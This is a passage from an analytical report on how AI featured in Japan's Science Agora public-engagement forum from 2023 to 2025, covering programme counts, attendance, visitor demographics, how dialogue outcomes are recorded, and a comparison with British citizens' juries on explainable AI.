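The programmes from 2023 to 2025 fall into three kinds. In some, visitors mainly debated AI. In others, they mainly tried out an AI system or something made with one. The third kind used AI to help run the forum.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | About 150 | 153 | 129 |
| Titles naming AI | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| AI as a subject of debate | 1 | 1 | 2 |
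| AI as a demonstration | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| AI as a tool for running the event | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the eighteen titles are demonstrations and four are debates. Some could be classified differently. Rikkyo's museum counts as a debate because its visitors came to talk, though they also looked at AI's output. The STEM Leaders session counts as a demonstration because participants first had to learn to use the technology, though discussion followed. Switching the categories of both would not change the totals. The count also omits programmes such as the JAAS booth, which posed questions about AI without naming it in the title.

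The balance partly reflects the format. A booth has to attract people as they walk past, and an AI critic that insults their drawings does this better than a question about regulation. Three of the four debates, by contrast, were scheduled sessions. A demonstration can still lead to a serious conversation, because a visitor who has just heard the AI mock a drawing may well ask what it knows about art. Whether this happens depends on the staff, and the lists do not show how often it did.

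### What visitors were asked about, and what is missing

The debates were mostly about private life: copies of one's personality, dead relatives, genetic risk and, more loosely, living alongside AI. Visitors have as much standing as experts on these questions and can discuss them without understanding how the systems work.

Several public questions about AI are absent from the titles and blurbs. No programme was about AI and job losses, the subject of the 2017 panel, although the STEM Leaders session on planning one's future came close. Copyright is also absent, even though there were booths that generated pictures. So are AI-made disinformation, facial recognition and liability for harm caused by AI systems.

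The record also contains nothing on loss of control, where AI systems act against their makers' wishes and people cannot stop them, or on severe misuse, such as using AI to carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons. These subjects may have come up in conversation, for example when AIST's researchers took questions about information security. In 2023, JST and an international federation of competitiveness councils held an online session on new risks and how to prepare for them. The session may also have covered AI, but JST's list gives only its title.

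The forum does hold sessions on frightening subjects. In 2023 a project called ReDURC held one on dual use, the problem that the same research can be used for good or harm. In 2025 Keio University held one on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Its title raised the question of whether they would become a threat to humanity. According to JST's programme, immune systems might fail to recognise them. Participants were to learn about the latest research, then imagine and discuss a world with such organisms.

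The same plan would work for a session on loss of control of AI. It is unknown whether anyone has proposed one, because JST does not publish rejected applications.

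## Who takes part, and what the dialogues lead to

Co-creation on AI works only if people affected by the technology attend, get a chance to speak, and reach someone who can act on what they say. JST publishes useful figures on attendance but much less on what happens afterwards.

### Attendance since 2019

According to JST's *サイエンスアゴラ2025 開催報告*, 4,186 people visited the 2025 forum, 3,815 at the Telecom Center Building and 371 at Miraikan. JST counted 1,410 exhibitors and 35 members of the press separately, so about a quarter of all attendees were exhibitors. The record is 10,574 visitors in 2020, when the pandemic moved the forum online. The dates and totals in the table come from JST, and the last column is calculated from them.

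| Year | Format | Days | Visitors | Visitors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | In person | 3 | 3,708 | 1,236 |
| 2020 | Online | 10 | 10,574 | 1,057 |
| 2021 | Online or hybrid | 7 | 9,875 | 1,411 |
| 2022 | Online or hybrid | 6 | 6,841 | 1,140 |
| 2023 | Online, then in person | 5 | 8,806 | 1,761 |
| 2024 | In person | 2 | 5,539 | 2,770 |
| 2025 | In person | 2 | 4,186 | 2,093 |

The year with the highest total attendance had the fewest visitors per day. JST's list of totals also doesn't show how JST counted people online. An online viewer who watched three sessions may count once or three times, and one who left after a minute may count as much as someone who spent all day in Odaiba. Comparing the in-person years is safer. Attendance in 2025 was 24% lower than in 2024 but 13% higher than in 2019, even though the 2019 forum lasted a day longer.

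### Who the visitors are

In 2024 JST recorded the occupations of the 4,654 visitors to the main building. Children of elementary school age or younger made up 26.7%, the largest group after "other" (27.8%). Clerical workers made up 13.4%, professional and technical workers 12.0%, and researchers of all kinds 3.9%. Secondary-school pupils made up 4.5% and students in higher education 5.7%.

The number of children was partly due to JST, which had sent flyers to elementary schools in Tokyo's 23 wards and so brought in more families, according to its *Science Agora 2025 Exhibition & Program Application Guidelines* (2025). In 2025 about 36% of visitors were children or students, almost the same share as the year before. But a questioner at the 2026 briefing said that JST had aimed its 2025 publicity at older pupils and that the youngest group had fallen to 20% of visitors. If so, the share of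 teenagers and students rose from about 10% to about 16%. This matters for the AI dialogues because teenagers are better able than young children to debate questions such as whether schools should allow chatbots.

About half of the 2025 visitors were there for the first time, so the forum reaches beyond its regulars. Of the 2,582 visitors in 2024 whose type of organisation JST recorded, only 5.6%, or about 145 people, worked in government. That category would include local government clerks visiting with their families as well as officials drafting AI rules.

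Visitors to a free science event have chosen to spend part of a weekend on science, which most people would not do. Suzuki (2025), in *Victorian Segmentを用いた科学技術への関心層分析*, analysed a survey of 5,000 people aged 15 to 69 commissioned by Japan's science ministry. Respondents were classified by whether they were interested in science, looked for information about it and found what they wanted. Of the 4,212 people who could be classified, 17% were actively interested, 41% might become interested and 42% had little interest. Almost three-quarters of the actively interested group were men.

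The survey did not cover Science Agora, but visiting science museums and planetariums appealed to 42.6% of the actively interested group, 15.2% of the middle group and 5.7% of the group with little interest. If Science Agora attracted adults in the same proportions, the most interested sixth of the population would make up nearly half of its adult visitors, and the least interested two-fifths about 15%. Distance matters too, since 1,624 of the 2,582 visitors whose home area JST recorded in 2024 came from Tokyo.

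An exhibitor cannot treat visitors' opinions as public opinion. If 80 out of 100 visitors to a booth say they would trust an AI to read their scans, the figure may be high mostly because people who like new technology stop at booths about it. The visitors' reasons could still be valuable, because one person can point out a problem the developers missed.

### How much discussion fits into a weekend

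The roughly 30 sessions planned for 2026, counting all subjects, had 30 chairs each (36 on the first floor), or 900 to 1,080 seats over two days. If attendance matched 2025's and nobody went to more than one session, at most about a quarter of visitors would get a seat.

In a 90-minute session with no talks, 30 participants would have three minutes each to speak, and 36 would have two and a half. If invited speakers took half the time, each participant would have 90 seconds in a group of 30, or 75 seconds in a group of 36.

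Organisers can give each person more time to speak by splitting the audience into groups. JST provides five tables on the upper floors and six on the first floor, enough for groups of six. In 45 minutes of group work, each person could speak for seven and a half minutes, but the organiser would need a note-taker at every table. One steering committee member said of the 2025 forum that a workshop format, chosen to make a programme more interactive, had involved few people for the floor space it used.

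AI took up a small part of this capacity. The three 2025 sessions with AI in their titles were all on upper floors, so together they had about 90 chairs, enough for 2% of that year's visitors. Booths allow more conversation. Each is open for 14 hours over the weekend, so one staff member could hold 84 ten-minute conversations. Since most AI programmes are booths, the quality of the dialogue on AI depends heavily on the people who staff them.

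### What happens to visitors' opinions

Since 2025, JST has required all exhibitors to send it a report within a week of the forum, for publication on its website. One 2024 exhibitor had complained about having only 90 minutes after a session to submit a report. On the 2025 form, JST asked what future the participants had discussed, what opinions and themes had come up, which keywords mattered, and what the exhibitor had learned and could use later.

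These questions are good for collecting ideas but poor for showing how many people shared them. The organisers could have reported "concerns about consent" whether 25 of the 30 people at the session on AI versions of the dead had opposed the idea or only two had. Exhibitors also write the reports on their own programmes, and they have little reason to record that visitors found the project pointless.

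JST deletes programme details after about five years, citing exhibitors' privacy and the management of their information, and it may delete these reports too. If so, the 2025 reports will disappear around 2030, although JST keeps general reports for every year since 2006. Policy can take that long to change, so someone checking whether a discussion in 2025 had influenced an AI guideline in 2031 might find no record of the discussion.

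Showing such an influence would require a record of what participants said and a later decision that refers to it, preferably with an earlier draft that lacked the point. The comments JST published from 2025 exhibitors are weaker evidence. One exhibitor said that talking with participants had suggested new possibilities for its current research, which does not show that the research changed. Another had enjoyed discussing realistic applications with interested members of the public, after getting barely feasible advice from experts. JST does not name these exhibitors or their subjects, so it is unclear whether any of them worked on AI.

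One 2025 symposium did aim to influence policy. According to JAAS's *サイエンスアゴラ 2025 で科学技術の持続的な発展に向けて対話の場* (2025), it would bring together the audience and people from politics, government, universities and the private sector, and carry working researchers' views into policy. JAAS wanted the discussion to contribute to the seventh Basic Plan for science, which the government was then drafting. The symposium focused mainly on researchers' careers and public trust in research, but JAAS also argued that generative AI was one reason to update research ethics, ten years after the science ministry issued its misconduct guidelines.

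This arrangement was more promising than most because policy experts were invited and the document could still be changed. But the press release came out before the event and describes only what was intended. Even if the finished plan called for new rules on AI in research, that would not prove the symposium was responsible, because many other people were asking for the same thing.

Visitors could also reach RISTEX directly, through the sticky notes on its Share Wall. JST's *Share Wall* (2025) asked them about surprises and hopes, and whether any possible effects of science and technology worried them. The question about worries matters because people at a cheerful science fair may not volunteer their fears. A note about AI would go to an institute that funds research on AI and society. JST's description does not cover what RISTEX does with the notes.

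### Arisa Ema's seats on government councils

Concerns raised in a workshop might reach the government through organisers like Ema, who ran many of the early AI dialogues. In teaching slides from Tokyo College, she lists her roles on public bodies, including the Cabinet Office's expert group on AI strategy and its council on principles for a human-centred AI society, an education ministry group on generative AI in schools, and Tokyo's council of experts on AI strategy. She has also advised the city of Kobe on using AI.

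Participants' views could reach policy through Ema. Someone could tell her at a workshop that they dreaded being washed by a machine in old age, and she could repeat this in a council meeting, where the council might agree and change its text. But her list of posts shows only that she was in a position to speak. Councils have many members, and she would have brought her own research to them even if she had never held a workshop. The link with Science Agora is weaker still, because her documented dialogues took place elsewhere.

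The slides, which include the task-sorting exercise from her university course, are on an education ministry website for schools, so teachers can use them to hold a dialogue on AI. This demonstrably spreads her method, but not the participants' opinions.

### Criticisms and JST's responses

JST gave no separate reply to the visitor who found the 2025 forum too focused on AI, saying only that it would consider how to respond to visitors' remaining comments. Few titles mentioned AI, and two sessions covered extreme weather and space, subjects the visitor wanted more of. But the comment may have been fairly accurate about the first floor, where visitors came in and AI was easy to notice. Three of the 14 booths there mentioned AI in their titles or descriptions, including the AI Booth Navigator.

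The steering committee made more serious criticisms. In 2025 its members found booths whose staff knew too little about their exhibits to hold a conversation, and one that seemed set up to collect survey answers for a graduation thesis. In 2024 they saw exhibitors who treated explanation as dialogue, and others who showed a technology or game without discussing why it mattered. They praised a booth that year, probably Rikkyo's, where visitors turned over works made by generative AI and found questions about future technology.

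JST responded by giving dialogue more weight in the 2026 selection. This should keep out programmes designed as lectures, but it will do less about badly prepared staff, because a professor can write a good plan and then leave the booth to a first-year student. A short briefing on likely questions would help that student more than another selection criterion.

A graduate student who visited in 2024 noticed a gap between what researchers wanted to share and what the public wanted to hear, and asked for more chances for the two groups to talk in depth. At the briefing for 2026, an exhibitor similarly worried that a programme of medium difficulty would not suit an audience full of small children. JST answered that it would publicise the forum as it had in 2025 and that exhibitors should choose their own target audience. This leaves exhibitors to do most of the work of matching their programmes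 to the audience, although they do not control who comes.

At a standing-room-only RISTEX session on science communication at the 2024 forum, Massimiano Bucchi, a sociologist of science at the University of Trento, questioned the motives behind such events. He presented an international study of how research institutions engage with the public, then asked whether their communication was meant to spread research findings or was mainly marketing.

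JST's account of the session records no direct answer. The discussion turned to peer review for science communication, more PhD graduates and better writers. Exhibitors' comments suggest that the answer is often both. One exhibitor in 2024 was pleased to have talked with people who did not know its work, and said it had definitely gained fans. Another, in 2025, hoped that a high-school pupil choosing a university might one day join its research. Recruiting students is legitimate, but an AI laboratory that wants to recruit them has a reason to avoid asking whether its work should go ahead. JST's rule against one-way promotion affects a programme's format more than the exhibitor's reasons for running it.

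### How a citizens' panel differs

The organisers of a citizens' panel, or citizens' jury, recruit a small group that resembles the wider population in age, sex and other respects. Members hear from experts, discuss a set question for several days and write conclusions for a body that has agreed to receive them.

In early 2019 Britain's data-protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office) and a health research centre commissioned two such juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester. Each jury's 18 members met for five days to consider whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if doing so made it less accurate. In two medical examples they mostly put accuracy first, but they gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. The regulator published the findings that June and drew on them for guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it issued with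 the Alan Turing Institute in 2020.

At six hours a day, each juror's share of the time was 100 minutes, compared with three minutes in a full session at Science Agora. The jurors also knew who would read their conclusions. It is hard to tell how much they changed the guidance, because the regulator also consulted industry and might have decided on its own that hospitals and employers need different rules. But anyone can compare the jurors' conclusions with the guidance, which is rarely possible with a conversation at a booth.

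A jury of eighteen people is too small to measure public opinion precisely, and the organisers' choice of experts can sway it. The British jurors also had to answer the question that the commissioning bodies had set. At Science Agora, the organisers of the session on AI versions of the dead chose their own subject, and visitors, including fourteen-year-olds, could debate it with them if there were seats available.
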